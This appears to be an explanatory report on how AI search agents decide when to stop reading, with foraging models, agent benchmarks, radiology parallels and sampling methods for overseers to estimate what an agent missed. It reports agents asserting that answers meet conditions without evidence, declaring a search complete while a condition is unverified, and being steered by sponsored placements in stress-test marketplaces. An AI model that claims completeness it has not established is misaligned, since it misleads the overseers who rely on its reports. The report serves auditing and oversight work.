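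| Giving-up time | after a set interval without a find | patches differ widely | a run of misses of the same length at the end of every visit |
| Bayesian updating | when the expected yield falls below a threshold | patches differ, and the forager knows roughly how | short visits to barren sources, and longer ones wherever there were finds |

Bayesian updating means revising an estimate as evidence comes in. In the simplest case that Green describes, the forager begins by treating every possible yield as equally likely. After t items with x finds, the probability that the next item is a find is

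(x + 1) / (t + 2)

Suppose an agent leaves a folder when the estimated chance of finding an injury in the next report falls below 5%. It would leave after 19 reports if it had found no injuries, after 39 if it had found one, and after 79 if it had found three. Each injury found means the agent reads another 20 reports before leaving. Green adds that considering only the next item is not always best, because a forager may do well to stay in a patch that seems poor, especially at the beginning, to learn how good it is.

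Some agents follow a fixed-time rule because of how they write their commands. For example, Salemi and colleagues' agent and GPT-5 both capped their search output, and the caps applied whether or not the first few matches were useful.

The best rule depends on how much patches differ. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) compared a fixed count with a giving-up time in a mathematical model with two kinds of patch. Each rule was measured against a forager that knows on arrival which kind of patch it is in. The fixed count achieved 99.9% of that forager's intake when all patches were alike, but only 27% when they were most unequal. The giving-up time stayed near 89% throughout. The two rules did equally well when rich patches were about 24% richer than average and poor ones 24% poorer.

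Folders in a real archive often differ by far more than that. In the incident archive, an agent that left each folder after finding five injuries would leave the clinic's folder, which has 200 injuries in 1,000 reports, after reading about 25 reports.

An overseer can look for these traces in a log, but several rules may fit the same record. Wilke and colleagues cite an experiment in which birds left rich and poor patches after about the same time without a find. This fits a giving-up time, but also other rules. Foragers also don't always use the rule that suits their surroundings. In Wilke and colleagues' own experiment, people made words from random letters and could switch to a new set at any time. The time since their last success strongly influenced when they switched, but they behaved the same whether the sets differed a little or a lot in quality.

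### Foragers that learn

Artificial agents can learn to forage by trial and error, but in the studies here they tended to stay too long. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches. The reward from a patch shrank with every step an agent spent in it, and the patch refilled when the agent entered the other one. The agents learned to stay longer when the patches were farther apart, as the theorem predicts, but on average they left 15.8 steps later than the optimum. This is probably because their training discounted future rewards, which made the next patch seem less valuable than it was. Agents trained with less discounting left closer to the optimal time.

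Fonseca and colleagues compared two learning methods on a similar task. One agent learned a model of its world and used it to predict what would happen next. It came close to the theorem's optimum, although it tended to overstay in at least three of the four test maps. The other learned from rewards alone and overstayed much more, staying longest on the map where it should have left soonest. The researchers did not tune either method's settings, which may partly explain the size of the gap.

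These foragers are small systems that move around simulated worlds, so their results do not predict when a language model will stop reading. The closest link to language models is *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026), which found that models listing animals become more likely to switch categories as the current one runs out.

A forager may also leave late deliberately, to learn about its surroundings. Kilpatrick and El Hady modelled one forager that seeks as much food as possible and another that seeks information. When all patches were alike but neither forager knew how much a patch held, the information-seeker stayed longer. In patches of ten items, the food-seeker left after a median of 3.5 time units when travel was easy and 8.2 when it was hard. The information-seeker left at about 31 in both cases, after nearly emptying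 the patch to find out how much it held.

The order reversed when the foragers knew what rich and poor patches were like but not how common each kind was. The information-seeker then left rich patches early, because each patch provides only one observation of how common its kind is, however long the forager stays. If a fifth of all patches are rich, an estimate based on ten patches is typically off by about 13 percentage points, and one based on 40 by about 6. An overseer who wants to know how many of the company's folders contain injuries therefore needs an agent to look into many folders. An agent that tries to find injuries as fast as it can has little reason to move on once it finds a rich folder.

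West and Dragut (2026), in *PatchScout*, built foraging rules into an agent system that collects web pages on a theme. It starts each patch with a search query, follows links from the results, judges whether each page is relevant, and decides when to try a new query. They chose themes for which lists of the target institutions already existed, so they could measure recall as well as yield. With a budget of 10,000 pages, four of the rules gave these results (in percent):

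| The system leaves a patch | Universities: relevant pages | Universities: recall | Autism support programmes: relevant pages | Autism support programmes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 50 pages | 62.3 | 16.1 | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| when its yield so far is below a fixed level | 52.6 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 39.1 |
| when its yield so far is below the average of earlier patches | 73.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 31.6 |
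| when its predicted yield is below the average of earlier patches | 77.7 | 20.3 | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The third rule is the closest to what an agent could do by watching its own results, but for universities it had very poor recall despite a high yield. The system read 2,457 pages in one patch, the University of Chicago's website. Of these, 2,399 were relevant, but they came from only 28 domains. Any page on a university's site counted as relevant, so the yield stayed near 98%, too high to trigger a move to another patch. If West and Dragut had counted new domains instead, the yield would have been about 1%.

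In the searches for autism support programmes, most patches had nothing relevant, so the average of earlier patches fell almost to zero. Few patches could then fall below that average, and the system kept following links in patches with nothing relevant. A fixed threshold worked better here, although West and Dragut had to choose it for each theme in advance.

### Whether an agent that forages well has read enough

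A developer might defend an agent's selective reading by pointing out that it forages efficiently. The full argument would be:

1. The agent left each source when its yield fell to the best average it could get by moving on.
2. Leaving at that point produces the most finds for the effort.
3. One find is worth as much as another, so the most finds are also the most valuable result.
4. Whoever sets the limit on effort also bears the cost of a miss.
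5. A source whose yield has fallen has little left in it.
6. Therefore the agent has read enough.

An overseer can check the first premise against a reading log, and Charnov's theorem supports the second if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that there is always another patch to visit, so the theorem applies to leaving one source for another, not to ending the whole search.

The premise that finds are interchangeable fails when a single document is decisive. Suppose one of the unopened incident reports describes a crushed hand and mentions that a manager had ordered the safety guard removed. It would be one of 255 in a count of injuries, but it could matter more in a lawsuit than the other 254 together. g(t) could measure the value of finds instead of their number, but the agent cannot know a report's value before reading it. It also cannot predict from a steady stream of minor injuries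 when a report like this will turn up.

West and Dragut report a real example in their results for accredited US law schools, where a single official directory lists nearly all the targets. Two commercial research agents, from Google and Anthropic, achieved 93.4% and 91.9% recall, which West and Dragut attribute to this directory. Their own system achieved at most 86.8%. It also reached the directory, but put the roughly 200 links there in the same queue as all its other links. Its scoring allowed only "relevant" or "not relevant", so it could not mark one page as worth hundreds of others.

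Foraging models assume that the forager bears the consequences of when it leaves. A bird does, because it goes hungry if it leaves too many berries behind, but an agent's stopping point depends on its training, instructions and token limit, which may not reflect what a miss would cost the company. Suppose reading a report costs one cent and each injury missing from the list leads to a $500 fine. Reading the remaining 19,000 reports would cost $190 and avoid $47,500 in fines. Even the 18,500 reports without a search word would be worth reading, since finding each of their 15 injuries would cost about $12. If the company only wanted a few examples for a training course, the agent could have stopped much sooner.

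Even in Charnov's own model, much of a patch can remain when its yield has fallen enough that the forager should leave. With a travel time of 1, 66% of the patch is still there at the optimal leaving time.

A wrong regex makes this problem worse, because the regex determines where the patch ends. A grep search for `injury` misses "injured" and "injuries", and it also misses "Injury" because grep is case-sensitive by default. Suppose this search matches 300 incident reports, of which 60 describe an injury. Once an agent has read all 300, its yield drops to zero because it has exhausted the patch, which is only the list of matches. The archive still contains 195 other injury reports, so recall is 24%.

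Yield can also appear to fall by chance. Suppose an agent reads the clinic's folder in random order and leaves after 20 reports in a row without an injury. One in five reports there describes an injury, so a run of 20 misses is unlikely at any given point, but it is likely to occur somewhere in a folder of 1,000 reports. The agent would leave early nearly nine times in ten, typically after reading about 300 reports and finding about 60 of the 200 injuries.

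### Using the theorem as a baseline

An auditor can still use the theorem as a baseline for judging an agent's departure times. Kilpatrick and El Hady point out that an observer can measure how long a forager stays and how many items it takes without access to its beliefs. An auditor can likewise measure both for an agent from the reading log and a record of which items were relevant, without access to the model's reasoning.

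For each source, the auditor calculates the yield over the last stretch before the agent left and compares it with the agent's average over the whole run, including searches and other steps that produced nothing. If the final yield was well above the average, the agent left early, and that source is a good place to resume reading. If it was well below, the agent stayed too long, which wastes effort but does not by itself leave more of that source unread. Staying longer is not necessarily a mistake, since the agent may also have been gathering information. Visits of identical length, whatever the yield, suggest a cap in the agent's code or tools.

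Suppose the 160 injuries in the incident archive were spread evenly through the 1,000 reports that the agent read. The first 100 reports and the last 100 would each contain about 16 injuries. Chance alone moves that count by about four either way, so a drop to 12 would mean little, but a drop to 2 would clearly show a falling yield. There was no drop here, so falling yield cannot explain why the agent stopped. It stopped after a round number of reports, which suggests a fixed limit. The 500 matching reports that it never opened contain 80 injuries and were still its best source.

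An auditor using the baseline would find those 80 but miss the other 15, which are among the 18,500 reports that contain no search word. The auditor would have to read over 1,200 of those reports, on average, to find one of the 15, so a forager that followed the theorem would leave them unread too.

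## When agents actually stop searching

According to the marginal value theorem, an agent should leave a source once its yield falls to the average available elsewhere. In recent experiments, some language-model agents stopped after one page of results, and others stopped only when their budget ran out. An overseer who knows why an agent stopped can better judge what it probably missed.

### Four reasons for stopping

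An agent may stop because it has enough evidence, because the search no longer produces anything new, because it has used up its budget of steps or tokens, or because it wrongly believes that it has seen everything. Each reason leaves its own trace in a reading log:

| Reason for stopping | What the log shows at the end | What would change the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | the last missing piece of evidence arrives just before the stop | moving that evidence earlier or later |
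| Falling yield | a stretch of results with few or no new finds | adding more finds to that stretch |
| Exhausted budget | a stop at the last permitted step, or at a round number | raising or lowering the limit |
| Mistaken belief that everything has been seen | unopened pages of results, or a search that the agent never reworded | a notice that more remains |

A single log often fits more than one row, so an overseer may need to change a setting and rerun the search. In the incident archive, the agent's round total of 1,000 reports suggests a limit. If the overseer doubles the limit and the agent reads all 1,500 matches, it will stop because the list has run out, and recall will rise from 63% to 94%. The agent would still be wrong to conclude that it had found every injury, because 15 are in reports that don't contain a search word.

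With logs from many runs, an overseer can test whether an agent's stops depend on the evidence at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, propose comparing runs that have reached the same step:

Δ = P(stop, if every result so far was useless) − P(stop, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Suppose 200 runs have reached their fifth result. In 100 of them, all five results were useless, and the agent stopped in 40. In the other 100, only the second result was useful, and the agent stopped in 10. Δ is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so this agent is more likely to stop when every result has been useless. An agent that stops after a set number of steps, or waits for the deadline, would stop equally often in both groups, so its Δ would be zero. A negative Δ means the agent is more likely to stop once it has found something useful.

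Comparing runs at the same step is essential. If a source fails from the start, useless results accumulate with each step, so an agent that only counts steps will seem to respond to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues originally planned to compare stops after four or five useless results with stops after one or two. On that measure, a simulated agent that stopped based only on the step count scored as high as +0.5.

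### Stopping at the first acceptable option

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop on a user's behalf. It used nine simulated online marketplaces and 52 requests, each with exactly one best product. Every request ran in two versions of a marketplace with the same products and prices. One version had no sales tactics, and the other used eight common ones, including sponsored placement, a ranking that favoured certain products, and charges that appeared late in the purchase. The favoured products never included the best one. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and in 17.3% with them.

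A harder set of five requests had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs without the tactics. With them, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the user's minimum requirements but was not the best product.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of position by moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the list and leaving everything else unchanged. Before the move, the agent visited the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, it visited the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Exposure alone cannot explain the increase in purchases, because the agent had usually looked at the product in its old position too.

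Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are a fair sample of the rest. Otherwise, whoever orders the list influences what the agent chooses. An archive has no sponsored slots, but its files still come in some order, so an agent looking for the year's most serious injury might settle for the worst one on the first page.

Using all eight tactics at once makes this a stress test rather than an estimate of how often shopping agents fail on real sites. Still, sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success on 20 general shopping tasks from 100% to 63.3% when the model was set to reason briefly.

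Agents can also stop early without finding anything acceptable. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to list every shop product that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent's tool returned only the first 100, none of which qualified. The agent concluded that no such product existed and left the output file empty. A log would reveal the mistake at once, because it would show a request for the first page and none for the second.

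That is a single case, but the benchmark's totals also suggest that agents explore too little. Zeng and colleagues tested seven models on the same kinds of task with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material to explore. For most models, the number of tool calls rose until the material reached about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% with the least material to 14.7% with the most, though part of the drop may be because the largest tasks exceeded its context window. Letting models write code that calls the tools helped, probably in part because a short loop can fetch every page. With 128,000 tokens of material, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 38.7% to 49.3%.

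### Searching on when results are useless

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite failure. They gave agents questions that require two facts, ten paragraphs to search for each question, and a budget of eight actions. In some runs they made the search tool return only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. At each step they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this question, so the question could not affect the search.

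The seven agents labeled the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept using it. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer from its existing knowledge, it got 114 right.

The agents might have been avoiding answers from memory, which is often sensible. An agent searching a company's archive should report that the search tool is broken instead of guessing at injuries. But some agents kept using the broken tool even when they had a second one that worked. Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the second tool by the fourth action on only 17% of questions, while the two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result.

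Telling agents about their budget changed when they stopped, but did not make that decision depend on the evidence. The original instructions left out the budget and the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added both, the three smallest models did answer, but 51–79% of their answers on a broken source came at the last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved their typical stopping point from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful.

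Showing the three models a running count of useless results did not help either, and Δ stayed negative for all of them. A software rule did work. After five useless results in a row, it removed every option except giving an answer. Δ rose to at least +0.33 for every model with a reported value, and doubling the budget no longer changed the stopping point. The rule itself makes Δ positive, so the better evidence is that every model succeeded more often on a broken source. The threshold of five suits this experiment because any source that recovered did so within three failures, but a real archive might need a different threshold.

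Most of these models are small, but Claude Sonnet 5 also had a milder form of the problem. It was the only agent whose stops partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

Agents can also match people's accuracy while searching much less efficiently. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of questions about 800 PDF documents. People and an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro used the same search engine, and both answered 82.2% correctly. People reached about 50% with their first query and the agent only about 12%, but the agent caught up by searching repeatedly. People correctly answered 54 questions that the agent got wrong, and the agent correctly answered 53 that people got wrong.

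The benchmark also measures how effort relates to success by sorting a system's answers by the number of steps they took and tracking how far accuracy strays from the average as the number of steps grows. A high score usually means the system spent much of its effort on questions it got wrong. People scored 14.6, and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2. When a query failed, people quickly changed strategy, whereas agents often reworded it slightly and tried again.

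### Why agents stop both too early and too late

Both findings follow if an agent's stopping point has little to do with the evidence, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose an agent always stops after 20 queries. It wastes 15 queries when the fifth completes the evidence, and stops 40 too soon when the question needs 60. Asking it to search more or less would reduce one error and increase the other.

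A slightly more realistic rule is to stop on finding something good enough to submit. In the marketplaces, the first page offered an acceptable product, so an agent following this rule would stop there. The broken search tool never returned anything acceptable, so the agent would continue until the budget ran out. The rule would also explain the negative values of Δ, although neither study tested it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some models answered early from memory when they were allowed to or were set to reason at length.

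The two errors can even occur in the same run. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. A second model followed each search and recorded two things for every possible answer and condition: whether the retrieved text supported the condition, and whether the agent seemed to believe that the answer met it. Ko and colleagues use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent treats a question as settled although at least one condition is unsupported or contradicted. They identify four patterns:

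- **Bare assertion:** the agent states that the answer meets a condition, without evidence.
- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent retrieves evidence against its answer but does not reject the answer.
- **Stagnation:** the last three steps add nothing new, while a condition is still unverified.
- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without ever having addressed one of the conditions.

An agent using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stagnated in 56% of cases and exited prematurely in 60%. These add up to more than 100%, so in some cases the agent did both, repeatedly searching for one condition without progress and then stopping before it had looked at another. The most accurate agent in the study, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly but answered 52.1% with at least one condition unverified, so some of its correct answers were partly luck or prior knowledge.

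### What longer searches would fix

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much agents might gain by searching longer. It covers 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on hard research questions. Annotators gave each failure one root cause, the earliest error that put the agent on course for a wrong answer. In 22.8% of the failures, the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. In the others, it mishandled what it had, for example by discarding the right candidate or accepting one that violated a condition in the question. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of all failures.

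The agents rarely corrected such an error by continuing to search. They made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake, and 45.4% of all their tool calls came after it.

The agents' median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Agents that explored more had a smaller share of failures from missing evidence (correlation −0.88), with 29–33% for those that explored least and 16–19% for those that explored most. More than half of the heavy explorers' failures came from mishandling candidates or ignoring conditions.

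Liang and colleagues conclude that more exploration moves failures to a later stage without removing them. The data cannot establish this, because they cover only failed runs and the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose an agent fails 100 questions, 30 of them for lack of evidence, and then explores more and solves 15 of those 30. Missing evidence now accounts for 15 of 85 failures, or 18%, and the share of other errors has risen from 70% to 82% even though the agent has made no new mistakes.

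The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only eight agents, which differed in more than how much they explored. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.98. The 22.8% may be too low. Liang and colleagues kept only failures whose cause annotators could identify from the record of the run, and evidence the agent never retrieved is the hardest to notice in that record. The share also depends on the task. In the incident archive, where the agent correctly judges every report it reads, all 95 missed injuries are in reports it never opened.

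### Radiologists and the second abnormality

Radiologists have known of a similar problem since the 1960s. If an image contains two abnormalities, finding one makes a radiologist more likely to miss the other. Early researchers thought that the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking, and the effect became known as "satisfaction of search".

Nobody tested that explanation for about 30 years, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. In the first test, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but they still missed more of the second abnormalities. A later experiment found shorter searches, but its 30-second limit cut off more than 80% of them. Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations with experimental support. Finding one target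 may prepare people to notice similar ones and overlook different ones, or it may use up attention and memory needed to find the next. In 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stated flatly that the idea that people stop searching early was incorrect.

Newer evidence has partly revived the idea. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest. They tested 60 people without medical training and a smaller group of radiologists, allowing an average of 30 seconds per image. Both groups found a faint face less often when the same image also contained an obvious one, and both tended to end their search early after finding the obvious face. The people who stopped soonest showed the largest effect. Searching for faces in a forest differs from searching for tumours, and the time pressure may have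 encouraged people to stop, but the study shows that early stopping can be a substantial cause of such misses.

Total search time can hide early stopping. Hollingworth and colleagues describe an earlier study of CT scans, which consist of many image slices. When researchers added an obvious nodule, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others, with no significant change in the total. An overseer who checks only how many tokens an agent read could similarly miss that it read more of one folder and less of the others.

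Expectations also affect when radiologists stop searching. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies in which experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The researchers told them in advance that 9, 15 or 22 of the images showed abnormalities. On the normal images, radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most. Stating a budget similarly changed when Zhang and colleagues' agents stopped.

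Experiments on people show that a searcher can miss an item either by never looking at it or by looking and not recognising it, though they cannot explain why a language model stops searching. Radiology researchers need eye-tracking equipment to tell these two kinds of miss apart, whereas an agent's overseer can use the reading log.

### Stopping when every claim has support

One remedy is to let an agent stop only when it has evidence for everything its answer requires. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, add such a check to an existing search agent:

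1. Before the search, a model turns the question into a list of claims that the evidence must support.
2. After each search, a second model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match. It keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
3. The agent stops once every claim has a match.

HALT was tested on three sets of questions with two sizes of the same model, which had opposite problems. The smaller model used all eight permitted searches on 78–88% of questions. HALT shortened its searches by 2–18%, with little change in accuracy, when the claims were generated from the question alone, and by 20–45% when cleaner claims were taken from the benchmarks' annotations.

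The larger model nearly always stopped on its own, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped while some claims still had no match. Roh and Han made it continue on those questions, which raised its accuracy over all questions by 2.8 to 7.1 percentage points with generated claims. The same check corrected both errors, as we would expect if the underlying problem is that the decision to stop depends too little on the evidence.

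Ko and colleagues tried a gentler version called LiveLedger, which shows the agent after each step which conditions the evidence supports but lets the agent decide when to stop. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and the share of answers with an unverified condition fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching reduced that share almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3% and added about 27 turns per question. LiveLedger had much less effect on Tongyi DeepResearch, raising its accuracy by 2.2 points and reducing that share by 0.7 points.

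LiveLedger may have worked better than the running count of useless results because a list of open conditions tells the agent what to look for next. In other tests, software helped more than written advice. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed record of the user's request and a tool for checking, before a purchase, whether its search was complete. On requests with 88 pages of results, the agent bought the best product in 80% of 15 runs with this software, but in only 13.3% with the same guidance in its instructions.

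### Evidence that no claim asks for

Any check of this kind depends on its list of claims. HALT fixes the list before the search begins, so the agent cannot add a claim suggested by something it reads. If the list leaves out something important, the agent may stop without looking for it, and the log will still show support for every listed claim.

Suppose the overseer asks whether anyone was injured at the company's Dock 4 in March. The list might require a report about Dock 4 in March and a description of an injury in it. The agent finds a report that matches both claims and stops. The list doesn't include a check for corrections, so the agent never opens a later report that withdraws the first because a clerk had entered the wrong dock.

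Medicine has the same problem when a scan ordered to investigate one condition also shows another. *Satisfaction of search awareness in trauma radiology* describes a patient who had a CT scan of the spine for back pain after a fall. The scan also showed a kidney growth of a type that is cancerous in 40–60% of cases. A radiologist who looked only at the bones, as the request implied, could have missed it.

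Claim checking, like evidence coverage, works poorly when the company requests every injury report. The company needs to know that no other report describes an injury, and no passage in the archive can establish that. The agent will never have grounds to stop if this claim is on its list, but without it, the agent can stop after finding a single injury.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) recommends that radiologists survey the whole image in a structured way before concentrating on the main finding. It describes a woman with a tumour in her right breast and a second in her left, which was visible on the original mammogram but overlooked. An agent could likewise open a few reports in every folder, whether or not they contain a search word, before following up its matches. This survey would not depend on a list of claims, so it might find an injury that nobody had thought to describe.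 But a short survey could easily miss rare items. If the agent opened 200 random reports from the 18,500 that contain no search word, it would have only about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the 15 injuries among them.

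## Estimating what was missed by sampling the unread part

A random sample of the unread reports can give an overseer a rough estimate of how many relevant ones remain, though it can easily miss rare injuries. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that the reports already read set no useful limit on what was missed, because they would look exactly the same if every unread report described an injury.

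Lawyers routinely check the unread part of a document collection by sampling it. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, often from collections too large to read in full. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, quote a judge who called sampling the only prudent way to test whether a keyword search is reliable. They define elusion as the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of unread items that are relevant.

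### The elusion test

An elusion test has four steps:

1. Use the reading log to list every item the agent did not read.
2. Have a program draw a random sample from that list.
3. Have a reader who took no part in the search judge each sampled item.
4. Multiply the share of relevant items in the sample by the size of the unread remainder.

Suppose the overseer of the incident archive draws 600 of the 19,000 unread reports, and the reader finds that three describe an injury. Elusion is then about 3/600, or 0.5%, which scales up to 95 missed injuries. Since the agent found 160, its recall is about 160/255, or 63%.

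This estimate happens to be exactly right, but it depends on only three relevant reports in the sample. With two, estimated recall would have been 72%, and with four, 56%. The overseer therefore needs a range. The usual method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, sets the upper end at the elusion rate that would produce three or fewer relevant reports in a sample of 600 only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end at the rate that would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. Here the 95% interval for elusion is 0.10% to 1.45%, or about 20 to 276 missed reports, which gives a range for recall of 37% to 89%.

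That is a wide range, but much narrower than the 0.8% to 100% the overseer could establish without a sample. It also requires no assumption about how similar the unread reports are to the read ones, because the program chose the sample at random.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

If none of the 600 reports describes an injury, the overseer still can't conclude that the agent found them all. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance of drawing n irrelevant reports in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

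p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after n items with no finds, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 600 reports the limit is 0.5%, which again comes to 95 missed reports. A completely clean sample would therefore show only that recall is probably at least 63%.

Ruling out a smaller number of missed reports takes a much larger sample. Any one missed report has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of a sample of n from an unread remainder of N. The chance that all m missed reports stay out is at most (1 − n/N)ᵐ. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set this equal to the permitted error δ, which gives

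n = N × (1 − δ^(1/m))

With N = 19,000 and δ = 5%, the sample sizes are these:

| Missed reports to rule out | Reports to sample | Minimum recall if none is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 590 | 63% |
| 50 or more | 1,100 | 77% |
| 20 or more | 2,640 | 89% |
| 10 or more | 4,920 | 95% |
| 1 or more | 18,050 | 100% |

An overseer who wants to be 95% sure of catching at least one of ten missed reports must therefore read about 4,900, or a quarter of the remainder. In an archive a hundred times larger, the overseer would have to read about 490,000 to have the same chance of catching one of ten. Sampling can show whether misses are common, but finding a handful of decisive documents this way takes a lot of reading.

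Without further assumptions, choosing reports more cleverly cannot greatly reduce the number that must be read. Suppose an audit may wrongly give the all-clear at most 5% of the time when ten or more reports are missing, and must give it at least 95% of the time when none is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, when none is missing, such an audit must read at least 1,710 of the 19,000 reports on average, even if it chooses each report based on the previous ones. To see why, suppose ten injury reports are hidden at random places in a remainder that had none. An audit that reads T reports has at most a 10T/19,000 chance of reading any of the ten. If it reads none of them, its findings are the same as for the clean remainder, so it gives the all-clear. T must therefore be large to keep that error down to 5%.

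These sizes matter most when the reader is a person. Oard and Webber cite an average of about 25 documents an hour in one legal exercise. At that rate, 4,900 documents would take nearly five working weeks, though short incident reports would go faster. If a language model could judge the reports reliably and cheaply, there would be little reason to sample.

### Low elusion and low recall

A search can fail and still have a low elusion rate. If relevant items are rare, nearly everything left unread is irrelevant, however badly the agent searched. If an agent read 1,000 incident reports and found none of the 255 that describe injuries, all 255 would be among the 19,000 it left unread. Its elusion would be 1.3% and its recall zero. Oard and Webber give the same warning about searches in large collections with few relevant documents.

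The remedy is to compare the number missed with the number found. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, an audit establishes that missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of a collection. If relevant items make up 1% of the collection, the audit guarantees only that recall is at least 50%. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the documentation for a widely used legal review program, describes one test that reports only elusion and another that also estimates prevalence and recall. It recommends the second to users who are unsure which to use.

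Even a very low rate of missed documents can amount to a large number, as a dispute involving the company Deal Genius shows. According to the law firm Sidley, an elusion test found two relevant documents in a sample of almost 2,400, a rate of 0.08%. The court-appointed official overseeing the exchange of documents applied that rate to the roughly 660,000 unretrieved documents and calculated that about 530 relevant ones remained. He concluded that the parties needed to consider more search terms. With only two relevant documents in the sample, the 95% interval for that estimate would run from about 70 to nearly 2,000.

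The sample in that case had 2,399 documents because that is enough to estimate any percentage to within two points with 95% confidence. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" on the number among lawyers. But the two-point margin applies to elusion, not recall, and two percent of 19,000 incident reports is 380, more than twice as many as the agent found. The interval is narrower when elusion is close to zero, but recall remains uncertain. If a sample of 2,399 unread reports contained 12 injuries, again 0.5%, recall would lie between about 49% and 77%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, therefore argue that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

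Estimating recall itself to within five points takes about 385 relevant items, because

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence and 0.5 is the recall at which the uncertainty is greatest. Yang, Lewis and Frieder point out that at a prevalence of 1%, a simple random sample would need some 38,500 documents to include that many. The incident archive has only 255 injury reports in total, so the formula needs a correction for small populations:

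n = 385 / (1 + 384/255) ≈ 154

To get a random sample containing 154 of the 255 injury reports, the overseer would need to read about 12,000 of the 20,000 reports. The agent has already found 160 injuries in the part it read, so the overseer could sample only the unread part, but that would still mean reading nearly 9,000 reports.

### Sampling some parts more heavily

Overseers can often get a better estimate with stratified sampling. They divide the unread remainder into groups, or strata, that they expect to differ, then sample each stratum separately, scale up each result by the size of its stratum, and add the results. In the incident archive, the obvious strata are the 500 reports that matched the regex and the 18,500 that did not.

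Suppose the overseer reads 150 of the 500 matches and 450 of the others, and finds injuries in 24 and 0 respectively. The estimate is

500 × 24/150 + 18,500 × 0/450 = 80 missed reports

The true number is 95, so the estimate is a little low. Over many repetitions, this design's typical error is about 28 reports, compared with 54 for a simple random sample of 600. A simple random sample would need about 2,100 reports to do as well. The gain comes from reading more of the stratum where injuries are common enough for chance to change the count a lot.

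In a larger example from Oard and Webber, a search of 500,000 documents retrieves 5,000, half of them relevant, and misses another 2,500 relevant ones. With 2,400 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, 95% of estimates of the total number of relevant documents fall between 3,172 and 7,190. Taking 10% of the sample from the retrieved documents, which are only 1% of the collection, narrows this range to between 3,583 and 6,622. That is as accurate as a simple random sample nearly twice as large. But taking half of the sample from the retrieved documents loses most of the gain, because it leaves too few of the sampled documents to represent the other 495,000.

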